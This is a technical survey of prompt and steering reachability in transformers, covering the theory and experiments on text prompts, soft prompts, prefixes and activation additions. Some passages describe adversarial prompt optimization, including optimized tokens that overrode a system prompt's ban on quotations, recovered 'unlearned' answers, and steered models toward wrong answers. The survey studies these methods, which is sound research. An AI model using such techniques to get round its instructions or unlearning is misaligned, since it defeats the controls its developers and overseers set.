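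Attention as transformers actually use it can produce any output vector, given the right input. Most current models apply layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, before a layer uses the vector, and then add the layer's result to the original vector. The output is x + f(LN(x)), where LN is the normalization and f is the layer. Because LN(x) has a limited size, f(LN(x)) has at most some length M, however long x is. An input x produces the output y if x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side is never longer than the length of y plus M, so it maps a ball of that radius into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some x in the ball solves the equation. The argument only requires f to be continuous, so it also applies to the MLP, and a stack of such layers can also produce any output.

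The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Jiang and Haghtalab let the intervener choose the input vector at every position and use as many positions as necessary. Bhargava and colleagues fix the initial state and limit the magnitude of the prompt's vectors. Neither result settles what text can do in a full transformer, where the intervener has to pick vectors from the embedding table and the model generates one token at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks through text prompts. To illustrate their theorems, they found input vectors that made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a *New York Times* article published in 2025, years after the model was trained. They read the words off the last layer at all positions rather than having the model generate them one at a time.

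### Searching for prompts on Wikipedia text

For whole models, the early evidence is experimental. In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, whose names give their approximate parameter counts in billions. They used passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as initial states. For each passage, they chose one target token and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, would make the model output the target next.

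The search started with the shortest prompts. For prompts of up to three tokens, it tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the one that made the target most probable, and then looked for the best token to put in front of it. For prompts of four, six, eight and ten tokens, it started with random tokens and repeatedly replaced one of them. It picked promising replacements using the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in each token's embedding would affect the target's probability. It then tested a batch of these replacements and kept the best.

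| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really comes next in the article | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considers likeliest | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| A token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary | 46.43% | Not tested | Not tested |

The first row rests on 5,000 cases for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. The second row has 1,875 cases for each smaller model, but they come from only 25 passages, each paired with 75 targets, and its 750 cases for Falcon-40b come from ten passages. One awkward passage could therefore account for dozens of failures, so the evidence for this row is weaker than it looks. The last row has 616 cases.

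The token that actually comes next in a passage is an easy target because it fits the passage and the model often already ranks it high. Tokens drawn uniformly at random mostly don't fit. But among those the search reached, the prompt length needed was about the same whether the model had originally ranked the token near the top or near the bottom. Some of the lowest-ranked tokens needed prompts of only four tokens or fewer.

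Finding a prompt that works proves that a target is reachable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is unreachable, because the search tries only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. For each of the longer prompt lengths, it ran 34 rounds with 768 candidates each, or about 26,000 prompts, while Falcon's vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens. The search succeeded in 46.43% of the 616 uniform cases, so the true share of reachable targets among them could be anywhere from 46.43% to 100%.

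Even the one-token search, which tries every token, can fail when a working prompt exists. It keeps the prompt that gives the target the highest probability, but that prompt may not rank the target first even when another does. For example, one prompt could give the target 40% and another token 45%, while a second prompt gives the target 20% and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of tokens. The search would keep the first prompt, although only the second produces the target under greedy decoding. Checking the top-ranked token after each one-token prompt would fix this without extra model runs, and a failure would then prove that no one-token prompt works.

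The failure rate for the true next tokens fell by a roughly constant factor with each token added to the permitted prompt length. If that trend continued, somewhat longer prompts would reach almost all of them. Bhargava and colleagues stopped at ten tokens and left open whether the trend holds for longer prompts or other models. They also left multi-token outputs to later work. Nosrati and colleagues still use the same definition of controllability in their 2026 survey, and say it is hard to measure because the state space is so large and unstructured.

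### Longer targets

A user can often get a model to output a particular paragraph by pasting it into the prompt and asking the model to repeat it. This makes outputs easy to reach when long prompts are allowed, but copying has limits. According to Meyer and colleagues, a transformer with bounded activations and limited precision can produce only finitely many strings, even with prompts of unlimited length. Attention depends on the proportions in which different vectors occur rather than on their number, so lengthening the prompt eventually stops adding inputs that the model can distinguish. They suggest this explains why models copy random strings almost perfectly up to some length and then fail abruptly.

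Prompts are more interesting when they are shorter than their outputs. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues tried to measure the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given string exactly in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024). They used the same gradient-guided swapping as Bhargava's group. Their program starts with five tokens, removes one whenever it succeeds and adds five whenever it fails. They applied it mainly to Pythia, a family of open models with publicly documented training data, and counted a string as memorized if they found a prompt with fewer tokens than the string.

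The search found such prompts for almost half of the famous quotations in the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia. It also found prompts for some Wikipedia sentences from the training data, mostly ones that appear many times on the internet. It found none for 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained.

The counting limit alone explains the failure on random strings, because with a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that even one of the 100 had a shorter prompt was at most about 0.2%. Ordinary prose takes far fewer bits per token. At five bits per token, seven prompt tokens could specify a 20-token sentence, so the news sentences may have short prompts that the search didn't find. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that their method gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt. They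 saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a random search that uses no gradients. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a quirk of one algorithm, but both methods could still have missed shorter prompts.

Their other tests show that ordinary requests can fall far short of what a prompt can reach. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 chat model from Meta, a system prompt telling it not to provide famous quotations. It refused a plain request for one, but adding a few optimized tokens to the request still produced the exact quotation. The system prompt changed the model's default response but hardly changed the number of optimized tokens needed to produce the quotation.

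They saw something similar after changing the weights. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of this, the model no longer completed any of the forgotten answers when given the question. But for a considerable share of them, the search still found a prompt that was shorter than the answer and produced it.

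### Whole tasks and newer models

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) looked for system prompts that change a model's answers across a whole benchmark, whereas a prompt optimized for one token or one quotation has to work only once. The experiments covered four models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, including two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series. The search requires only text access to the model. A language model writes 24 candidate prompts, the search program scores each on sample questions, and the language model writes variations on the best five. The program repeats this for three rounds.

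Unusually, the prompts also had to look unrelated to the task. For mathematics problems, a filter removed any candidate containing words such as "equation" or "calculate". The remaining prompts contained instructions about tone, persona or ritual, along with a request to answer the user directly.

On seven benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% with these prompts, 68.0% with prompts from an optimizer with access to the task, and at most 60.1% with standard all-purpose instructions such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. On the other three models, the best ordinary method scored higher than these prompts by about one point or less. Part of Qwen3.5-27B's gain may have come from prompts that helped it finish its answers in the expected form. With the ordinary prompts, it scored between 47% and 83% on grade-school arithmetic, which is low for a model of its size.

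The search could also push models toward always choosing option A, choosing wrong answers, or answering arithmetic questions with even numbers, prime numbers or numbers below 10. For most of these goals, the prompts it found worked better than a direct order such as "Always pick the first answer". Batorski and colleagues take this as evidence that unrelated text can steer models. The evidence is only partly convincing, because for some goals they told the prompt-writing model to evoke related themes, such as misdirection when they wanted wrong answers. They also compared the best of many candidate prompts with a single unoptimized direct order.

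Neither objection matters much for reachability. A prompt that makes the model choose option A works, whatever its words appear to be about. The direct order succeeded less often, which shows that asking plainly for a behavior can understate how consistently another prompt would produce it. However, these prompts have no ten-token limit, so the results can't extend the figures for Falcon and Llama to newer models. Repeating the Wikitext experiment on current models would take little compute, roughly two minutes on one data-center chip for each case at each prompt length with a 7-billion-parameter model.

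### Sampling prompts and counting what turns up

*GenCtrl*, a toolkit that researchers at Apple and two universities released in January 2026, starts with randomly drawn prompts instead of searching for a prompt that produces a chosen output. The user chooses how to draw the prompts, runs the model on each and records the readout. This works for any model and needs only text access, provided that the readout values lie within a limited range.

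Because text prompts can reach only a countable set of outputs, it isn't very useful to ask whether one gives a formality score of exactly one third. The *GenCtrl* team use a quantized reachable set, which contains every value within a chosen tolerance of a value that some prompt produces. With a tolerance of 0.1, they divide the scores from 0 to 1 into ten bins. (They write the tolerance as γ, which has nothing to do with the γ in the attention theorem.)

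The first theorem gives the number of samples needed to find every bin that isn't too rare. Suppose that a randomly drawn prompt lands in a certain bin with probability at least p. The chance that m independent draws all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. With N bins, the chance of missing one or more such bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, the number of draws must satisfy

m ≥ ln(δ/N)/ln(1 − p),

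and it must also be at least N, since each draw hits only one bin.

For N = 10, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives 104 draws, after which one can be 95% confident of having seen every bin that at least 5% of draws would hit. The formula makes no assumption about the model. It requires few draws for common outcomes, but about 5.3 million when p is one in a million. If only one prompt in a thousand reaches some bin, 104 draws have a 90% chance of missing it.

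To check the theorem, the team scored 10,000 replies from Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, and treated the result as the true distribution. They then ran the estimate 200 times. With 104 draws, the estimate reached the confidence level the theorem guarantees, though about 40 would have been enough. The bound is less than three times that number, so it is not wasteful for this model and task.

The worked example in the appendix understates the number of samples needed. It tests whether prompting can reach a range of toxicity scores, with eight bins, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, and gives the required number as 2,204, but the formula gives 5,073. With 2,204 samples, the bound on the chance of missing a bin is 88% instead of 5%.

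The paper also states that a target missing from the estimate is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that fewer than a fraction p of prompts drawn this way would reach the target, and prompts drawn from a different distribution could reach it every time.

### From one initial state to many

A model may easily reach a formal tone after a polite opening but never after a string of jokes. *GenCtrl* accounts for this dependence on the initial state by defining the α-controllable set, which contains the output bins that can be reached from a fraction of at least 1 − α of initial states. A bin counts as reachable only if a random prompt hits it with probability p or more. For example, if three of four possible openings can lead to a five-letter reply, then five letters belongs to the set for α = 0.25 but not for α = 0.1.

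The estimate is simple: draw k initial states, estimate the reachable set of each one, and keep only the bins that appear in all k. The second theorem calls for

k ≥ ln(εδ_C)/ln(1 − α)

initial states. Here ε limits the bins that the estimate wrongly includes, weighted by the share of initial states that reach them, and δ_C is the chance of exceeding this limit. The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k, where δ_R is the chance of error in each reachable set. Those small errors add up over many initial states, so each reachable set needs more samples than it would alone. For the settings in the experiments (α = 0.1 and 0.05 for ε, p and the overall error) and ten bins, 62 initial states with 201 conversations each are enough. That makes about 12,500 conversations for one model and one task.

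This estimate can wrongly exclude bins near the boundary of the controllable set. A bin that 95% of initial states can reach belongs to the α-controllable set for α = 0.1. But the estimate drops a bin if even one sampled initial state misses it, and the chance that 62 randomly drawn initial states all reach this bin is only 0.95⁶², or about 4%. The paper rules out such errors in a footnote, but this example shows that they are likely. So when the method finds a value outside the controllable set, the cause may be one or two unusual initial states.

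Sampling can also wrongly include bins whose probability is slightly below p. If half the initial states give a bin a 5% chance and the other half give it 4%, the bin doesn't meet the definition, but 201 draws will nearly always find it from every initial state. This error is fairly harmless to someone asking what is reachable, because the model did produce the value each time.

### Formality in three small models

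In its main language experiment, *GenCtrl* asked models to write a story with a given level of formality. Mistral-7B wrote the conversation openings used as initial states. The first request gave the level as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scored the formality of each reply. If the score was off, the model received an automatic message with the requested level, the actual score and whether the text was too formal or too informal. Conversations lasted up to five turns, and the models used greedy decoding.

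The team tried this with a bare request and with one that included five sample sentences at different levels of formality. They ran other tasks the same way, including one that asked for a sentence with a given average word length between 2 and 10 letters.

| Model | Formality, no examples | Formality, five examples | Word length, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Part of the range | Part of the range | 18% of the range |
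| Qwen3-4B | Part of the range | Full range | 7% of the range |
| Gemma3-4B | Part of the range | Full range | 61% of the range |

The entries show how much of the range lay in the estimated controllable set after five turns. Without examples, all three models tended toward formal text. Examples helped Qwen and Gemma more than feedback did. Their first replies after seeing examples covered more of the range than their replies after five turns of feedback without examples. Feedback helped SmolLM3 more than examples did.

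A model that wrote formal text when asked for informal text, and vice versa, could still cover every bin, so the team also measured the gap between the requested and actual scores. For Qwen3-4B with examples, the average gap had a median of 0.09 across initial states, the smallest of the three. In one conversation, the model was asked for 25.65% formality and scored 12.27% on its first try and 25.24% on its second. In another, it was asked for 96.31% and kept scoring above 99.6%, even though it was told each time that the text was too formal.

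Larger models did better. In Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, given no examples, the controllable share of the formality range kept rising up to 14 billion. The match between request and result improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then leveled off. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with an expected 0.33 for random scores. (The paper's text gives five turns for this test, but a figure caption gives one.) Word length and strings with a requested number of characters showed a similar trend. All of these models are small by current standards, so we can't infer much about the largest models from these results.

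*GenCtrl* describes controllability as fragile, which suggests a broader result than it measured. Its formality test used one fixed prompt template with a single varying number, followed by automatic feedback. The guarantee covers only that distribution of prompts, with the chosen scorer and conversation openings, and the paper states that it doesn't carry over to other choices. "Not controllable" here means that this template failed to produce some values often enough from all the sampled openings, so other prompts might still work.

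In the word-length task, for example, Qwen3-4B covered only 7% of the range, often producing stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. Yet a user could write a sentence with an average word length of eight letters and ask the model to repeat it, and a model of this size would very probably comply. Sampling more prompts from the template would never include that request, because it doesn't fit the template.

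### Where search and sampling come apart

If exactly one token in a vocabulary of 65,000 works as a one-token prompt for some output, drawing 104 tokens at random has a 0.16% chance of finding it. With ten bins, the formula in *GenCtrl* requires about 340,000 random draws to be confident of catching something this rare, about five times as many as trying every token once. Trying every ten-token prompt is impossible, and random draws are very unlikely to find a working prompt if such prompts are very rare, but a search guided by gradients or earlier results can still find one in minutes.

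Sampling is better than search for studying ordinary use. If the sampled prompts resemble what customers type, sampling can provide a useful 95% guarantee about everything that happens in at least 5% of conversations, which a search can't do. An optimized string of unrelated tokens shows that an output is reachable, but not that any customer will see it.

A search program that starts from random tokens is a way of sampling prompts, so repeated failures can be used to estimate an upper limit on its success rate. If 59 independent runs all fail to reach a target, we can be 95% confident that the program succeeds in fewer than 5% of its runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At two minutes a run, this takes about two hours for one target. The conclusion applies only to that program with those settings, and a better search method could still reach the target.

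## What learned continuous prompts can reach

Anyone who runs the model can train a soft prompt instead of searching for a text prompt. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers in the soft prompt's vectors to make the target output more probable. These vectors don't have to match those of any text token, so soft prompts should reach more outputs than text prompts.

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove that a soft prompt can make a fixed transformer approximate any function in a large class. They also prove that, for a one-layer transformer, there are pairs of questions that no soft prompt of any length can make it answer as required. Both results hold because Wang and colleagues design the transformer's weights for the first proof and take them as given for the second.

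### Text prompts, soft prompts and prefixes

With the same number of positions and no other limit, a soft prompt can reach every output that a text prompt can, and a prefix can reach every output that a soft prompt can. The model turns each text token into an embedding, so a soft prompt made of those embeddings has exactly the same effect as the text. A prefix has the same effect as a soft prompt if it consists of the keys and values that the model computes for the soft prompt at every layer.

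Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, set out this ordering and explain why a soft prompt can't reproduce the effect of every prefix. A soft prompt can use vectors outside the embedding table, but it sets only the input to the first layer, and the weights determine what its positions hold in later layers. A prefix sets the keys and values at each layer separately, so it can combine them across layers in ways that no single input would produce.

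Having more possible prompts does not guarantee more outputs, but LLaMA-7B gave more distinct completions with one soft-prompt vector than with one token. Petrov and colleagues tried each of the model's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. By varying a single soft-prompt vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions, and that list is incomplete.

The difference can be greater when the same prompt has to work for many questions. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question. There are only three possible one-token text prompts, so they can select at most three of the 27 assignments. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one soft-prompt vector can select any of them. The vector lists the three answers as numbers, and the model outputs the one listed for the question.

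### Universality with purpose-built weights

Wang and colleagues use a similar lookup for functions of continuous inputs. They require only that a function's output never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. For example, if a function's input and output are both single numbers between 0 and 1, each rounded to ten levels, there are 10¹⁰ ways to assign an output level to every input level. A prompt of ten numbers, each with ten levels, can give every assignment its own code. The transformer's layers then map each combination of code and input to the right output. Finer rounding reduces the error, but it needs a longer prompt and a different transformer, because the rounding is built into the weights.

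*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that much smaller models are enough. A single attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function when given the right prefix. The paper also bounds the prefix length needed for a given precision. For functions that map one sequence to another, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the sequence's length, according to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025).

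*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes an eight-layer transformer that needs only short prompts, but its first layer uses a specially designed activation function. The proof builds on a theorem that a network of fixed size can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. This requires numbers with unlimited digits, because a fixed quantity of 16-bit numbers can take only finitely many combinations of values.

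Hsu and Lai (2026) point out in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that training may never produce such weights. They ask what prompts can do when the weights are neither designed nor trained.

### A random layer that does regression

Hsu and Lai's model is a single-head attention layer with random weights. The target is a function f that maps a point x to a number. The model receives a soft prompt followed by x, and the same prompt has to work for every x.

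The construction imitates kernel regression, a standard statistical method for estimating f(x) from known examples. Given support points x₁, …, xₙ with values y₁, …, yₙ, the method estimates f(x) as a weighted average of the values. Example i has weight exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²), so examples closer to x count more. The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Attention also computes a weighted average with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai make each prompt vector represent one example. Expanding the exponent gives

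−|x|²/2h² + x·xᵢ/h² − |xᵢ|²/2h².

The first term is the same for every example and cancels out of the average. The rest is x times a fixed vector, plus a constant. A query-key score has this form too when the prompt vector stays the same and x varies. Each prompt vector pᵢ therefore has to meet three requirements:

- The part of its score that depends on x must equal x·xᵢ/h².
- The constant part must equal −|xᵢ|²/2h² + β, where β is the same for all prompt vectors.
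- Its value must equal yᵢ.

Because x also attends to itself, attention has a term that kernel regression doesn't. Adding the constant β to every prompt score multiplies the prompt's unnormalized weights by e^β, so a large enough β makes this term negligible.

If x has three coordinates and the prompt vectors have 256 entries, these requirements amount to five linear equations in 256 unknowns. A solution exists whenever the five rows of coefficients, which come from the model's weights, are linearly independent. Random weights satisfy this condition with probability 1. A formula then gives the shortest solution without any training.

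For example, let f(x) = x², with support points at 0, 0.5 and 1. With h = 0.25, the estimate at x = 0.5 is 0.30 instead of 0.25, because the support point at 1 raises it. Reducing h to 0.1 corrects this. But at x = 0.25 the estimate is then 0.125, twice the true value, because the layer averages the values at the two nearest support points. Adding a fourth support point at 0.25 lowers the estimate there to about 0.07.

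Better accuracy requires more prompt vectors and a smaller bandwidth h, which increases the vectors' norms (lengths). In the first requirement, the term xᵢ/h² for the support point at 1 rises from 16 to 100 as h falls from 0.25 to 0.1. For smooth functions on a two-dimensional surface, Hsu and Lai prove that with n prompt vectors, the mean squared error falls roughly as 1/√n, while their bound on each vector's norm grows as √n. Quadrupling the number of vectors therefore roughly halves the error bound and doubles the norm bound.

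Hsu and Lai tested the construction on noisy examples of a function on a sphere, with a 256-dimensional layer. Prompts computed from the formula had almost exactly the same error as kernel regression. When the maps into and out of the attention layer were also random, the formula's prompts still worked, but prompts trained by gradient descent learned nothing useful. They attribute the failure to attention scores too large for gradient methods to handle. So a failed training run, like a failed text search, doesn't prove that an output is unreachable.

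The theorem shows less about language models than "universal" suggests. The n examples in the prompt supply all the information about f, and the layer only interpolates between them. The model also has no MLP, residual connection, causal mask or layer normalization, and Hsu and Lai leave open what adding them would do.

### Why a norm limit matters

The bound on the norm describes Hsu and Lai's own formula, so vectors with smaller norms might work equally well. But some growth in the norm is unavoidable in their layer. Suppose no prompt vector's norm exceeds M. Moving x by one unit then changes a prompt vector's score by at most a constant times M, and the vector's value is at most another constant times M. The output is an average of such values, so its slope has a maximum that depends on M and the weights but not on the number of vectors. The layer can approximate a steeper function only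 to a limited accuracy, however long the prompt is. Without the norm limit, it can approximate that function to any accuracy.

Layer normalization imposes such a limit automatically, since increasing a soft-prompt vector's norm doesn't raise its attention score in the first layer. Prefix tuning avoids this limit because it inserts keys and values after the normalization. Later layers can still combine shallow functions into steep ones, so the slope argument doesn't bound a deep model as a whole.

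Wang and colleagues prove a limit for deeper models under strong conditions. They assume norms and weights small enough that each attention or MLP block's result always changes by less than its input does. Since the model adds this result to the input, two different inputs can then never give the same output vector, and no prompt within the norm limit can make the model do a task that requires them to. But tasks hardly ever require this, because they usually need only the same token, which many different vectors can produce.

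They also trained a soft prompt on LLaMA-7B for a language-understanding benchmark, and the prompt's norm rose until the loss leveled off. This fits the idea that vectors with larger norms can do more, but norms often grow anyway when training starts from small values.

### What a prefix can't change within a layer

In a trained layer whose weights stay fixed, a head at the word "tomato" might give 60% of its attention to "salad", 30% to "fresh" and 10% to "the". A prefix adds its own scores to the softmax. If the prefix receives half of the total attention, the three words are left with 30%, 15% and 5%.

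The layer's output is the same kind of weighted average that Bhargava and colleagues use for text prompts. If the prefix takes a share a of the attention at some position, the output there is

(1 − a)t + as,

where t is the output without the prefix and s is the prefix's value vector. The prefix shrinks the original output and adds a bias in the direction of s. It can't change the ratios among the words of the text, so "salad" still gets twice as much attention as "fresh". This is the main result of Petrov and colleagues' 2023 paper.

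With several prefix vectors, s is their weighted average, and its direction can differ from position to position. Petrov and colleagues found little such variation in practice, because each prefix vector's share of the attention stayed nearly constant across inputs.

The formula also explains why no prompt can produce the required answers to certain pairs of questions. Wang and colleagues choose two questions that end in the same token. The final position then has the same query in both, so a prompt moves both outputs toward the same point s. Suppose the first output has to move from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and the second from (1, 0) to (2, 0). No point s lies both directly above (0, 0) and directly to the right of (1, 0). Adding prompt vectors doesn't help, because attention still averages them into one s. When Wang and colleagues trained prompts on such pairs, the error stopped falling beyond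 a certain prompt length, while training the MLP's weights reduced it almost to zero.

If both outputs had to move up by 1 instead, no prompt could do it exactly, but some could come close, and the norm limit again determines how close. With s = (0.5, 1000) and an attention share of 0.1% in both cases, the outputs are (0.0005, 1) and (0.9995, 1). If the second coordinate of s can't exceed 10, the share has to be 10%, and the outputs are (0.05, 1) and (0.95, 1).

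The argument so far covers a single layer. The next layer computes its queries and keys from activations that already contain the bias, so a prefix can change that layer's attention pattern. Petrov and colleagues show that this influence is narrower than that of fine-tuning, which can change how queries and keys interact, but they don't prove a strict limit for deep models. They tested what prefixes can do in practice by training small transformers on number sequences.

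| What the model had learned | What the prefix had to make it do | Accuracy with the trained prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% |
| Sorting either way, adding 1, adding 2 | Do a chosen one of these | 90–98% |
| The same four tasks, with 40 layers | Sort in ascending order, then add 1 | 93% |
| The same four tasks, with 40 layers | Replace each number with how often it occurs | 1% |

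Full fine-tuning reached 85% on the first task, and a similar model learned to count with a small LoRA update. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can select or combine skills that the model already has but may be unable to add new ones. They leave open how far this applies to large models, which have many more skills to combine. Their 2024 universality theorem doesn't conflict with this conclusion, because it uses a model with purpose-built weights that works without a new attention pattern.

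A learned prompt's length also limits how many questions it can set the answers to. Wang and colleagues proved that, in a one-layer transformer, setting the answers to n questions can take at least n prompt vectors. In 2025, Meyer and colleagues proved that, in transformers of any depth, the number of questions whose answers a prompt can set grows at most linearly with its length. In 2026, they proved a separate limit on the length of strings.

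Text prompts also have a problem with long answers. Yu and colleagues prove that, for a given set of questions, a transformer can be designed so that some text prompt produces each possible combination of answers up to a fixed length. If the answers can be any length, no transformer can do this for some sets of questions, even if the prompt's length can grow polynomially with the answers' length, because a very long prompt leaves the question too little influence on the output.

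### Prompts as evidence

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian statistics to explain why a prefix might be able to select an old task but not create a new one. Suppose a model's training sequences come from many sources. The best predictor starts with a probability for each source and updates these probabilities after every token, so a prompt serves as evidence about the source. If the target is a single source from the training data, enough evidence will identify it. No evidence can raise a source's probability from zero, so a prompt may be unable to reach a new source. A mixture of sources is also difficult to reach, because more evidence usually leaves only one of them likely.

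Genewein and colleagues tested this on coin flips. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on sequences of 100 flips. For each sequence, they drew the coin's chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1. After k heads in n flips, the ideal predicted probability that the next flip is heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of six flips with one head gives a prediction of 2/8, or 25%, and a prompt with no heads gives 12.5%. Neither matches the target, and the prediction keeps changing as more flips arrive. None of the 64 possible six-flip prompts reached the optimum in testing, but a soft prompt of six trained vectors did. It still worked nearly as well over 200 flips, although it was trained on sequences of 50.

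The second target was a mixture in which each sequence came from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin with equal probability. The ideal predictor starts at 50% and moves quickly toward one of the two coins, predicting 68% after a single head. A prompt of three heads and three tails also makes the trained model start at 50%, but after one more head it predicts only 5/9, or about 56%. This is because the prompt is evidence for a nearly fair coin, which the mixture doesn't contain. No prompt made of flips can match the mixture, because flips always turn a uniform distribution into a belief with one peak, and the mixture has peaks at 20% and 80%.

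No type of prefix reached the optimum on the mixture. Soft prompts came closest, and those with 25 vectors did little better than those with six. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached the optimum on the transformer. The Bayesian argument covers only prompts made of real flips, so the evidence that soft prompts can't reach the optimum is ten failed training runs, which is weaker than a proof.

Even an untrained transformer with a soft prompt came surprisingly close to the optimum on the same mixture, though it got worse quickly beyond the 50 flips used to train the prompt. So a transformer with random weights can do much of the computation that the mixture needs, which fits Hsu and Lai's theorem.

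The limit on mixtures also depends on what the model saw in training. Genewein and colleagues note that if every training coin had come up heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, a balanced prompt would leave both possibilities open. At the other extreme, a predictor that gives every computable source some starting probability can imitate any of them after a suitable prompt, though that prompt may have to be very long. A language model lies somewhere between these cases, and nobody has a list of the sources in its training text.

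### What each theorem holds fixed

The order in which the accuracy and the weights are chosen matters, as well as the assumptions. Wang and colleagues choose the accuracy first and then build a transformer that reaches it, whereas Hsu and Lai draw the weights first and show that the same layer can reach any accuracy with a long enough prompt.

| Theorem | Weights | Depth | Limits on the vectors | Target | Reachable? |
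|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, universality | Built for the chosen accuracy | Many layers | None on their number | Functions with a limited slope | Yes, approximately |
| Petrov and colleagues, 2024 | Purpose-built | One head, or more layers for sequences | None on their number | Continuous functions | Yes, approximately |
| Hsu and Lai | Random | One attention layer | None on number, norm or precision | Smooth functions that return one number | Yes, approximately |
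| Petrov and colleagues, 2023 | Any | One attention layer | None | New attention ratios among the text's tokens | No |
| Wang and colleagues, two questions | Any that meet mild conditions | One layer | None | Two specified output vectors | No, for some pairs |
| Wang and colleagues, norm limit | Small | Any | Limited norm | The same output vector for two inputs | No |
| Meyer and colleagues, string length | Any | Any | Limited size and precision | Every string of a given length | Only up to a length that grows with the number of vectors |

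None of the universality theorems covers a deployed language model, which combines trained weights, dozens of layers and limited numerical precision. The 2023 result on attention ratios applies to such a model's first layer, and only the result in the last row bounds the whole model without special conditions on its weights.

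## What activation additions can reach

Unlike a soft prompt, a steering vector acts directly on the positions that produce the output. If the vector has a small norm, the change it causes in the output is roughly a matrix times the vector, so the reachable set has a simple shape. Vectors with a large norm can force almost any next token, but the resulting text is usually incoherent.

### Making and adding a steering vector

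A steering vector is usually the difference between two average activations. In the code-safety example in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), the vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average activation at a chosen layer over safe prompts and μ₋ is the average over malicious ones. During generation, software replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v is (2, 0), and a strength of 0.5 turns the activation (0, 4) into (1, 4). A negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction.

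Contrastive activation addition, a common variant, uses pairs of examples that share a question but have opposite answers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applies it to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and picks the layer where steering shifts the behavior most. The best layers were between 11 and 16 in the three 32-layer models, and between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, add a vector at every layer, but only at the last token position.

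The length of the addition, |αv|, is a better measure of the budget than the strength α, because the effect of α depends on the length of v. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* that on two of three models, vectors taken from a trained classifier needed an α about 20 times as large as difference-of-means vectors did. To compare layers and models, Raj divides |αv| by the average length of the activations at that layer, so adding a vector of length 10 to activations of length 50 gives a relative strength of 0.2.

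### Small additions reach an ellipsoid

Let F be the function that the later layers compute from the activation h, with the rest of the context fixed. For a small addition u,

F(h + u) ≈ F(h) + Ju,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each input number.

Suppose the activation and the output each have two coordinates, J = diag(3, 0.1), and an addition can have a length of at most ρ = 1. The later layers then triple the first coordinate of an addition and shrink the second to a tenth. Adding (2/3, 0) shifts the output by 2 along the first axis and is within the limit. Shifting the output by 0.5 along the second axis would require adding (0, 5), which is five times the limit, so that shift is unreachable.

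The permitted additions form a disc of radius 1, which J maps to an ellipse with half-axes of 3 and 0.1. A shift (y₁, y₂) is reachable exactly when (y₁/3)² + (y₂/0.1)² ≤ 1. Shifts of 2.5 along the first axis and 0.08 along the second are each reachable alone, but making both at once requires an addition of length about 1.155, which exceeds the limit of 1.

The same reasoning works for any J. The singular value decomposition factors J into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, where rotations may include reflections. The first rotation leaves the ball of permitted additions unchanged, the stretch turns it into an ellipsoid, and the last rotation orients it. The lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are ρ times the singular values of J. If a singular value is zero, the ellipsoid is flat in the corresponding output direction, and no addition shifts the output in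 that direction as long as the approximation holds.

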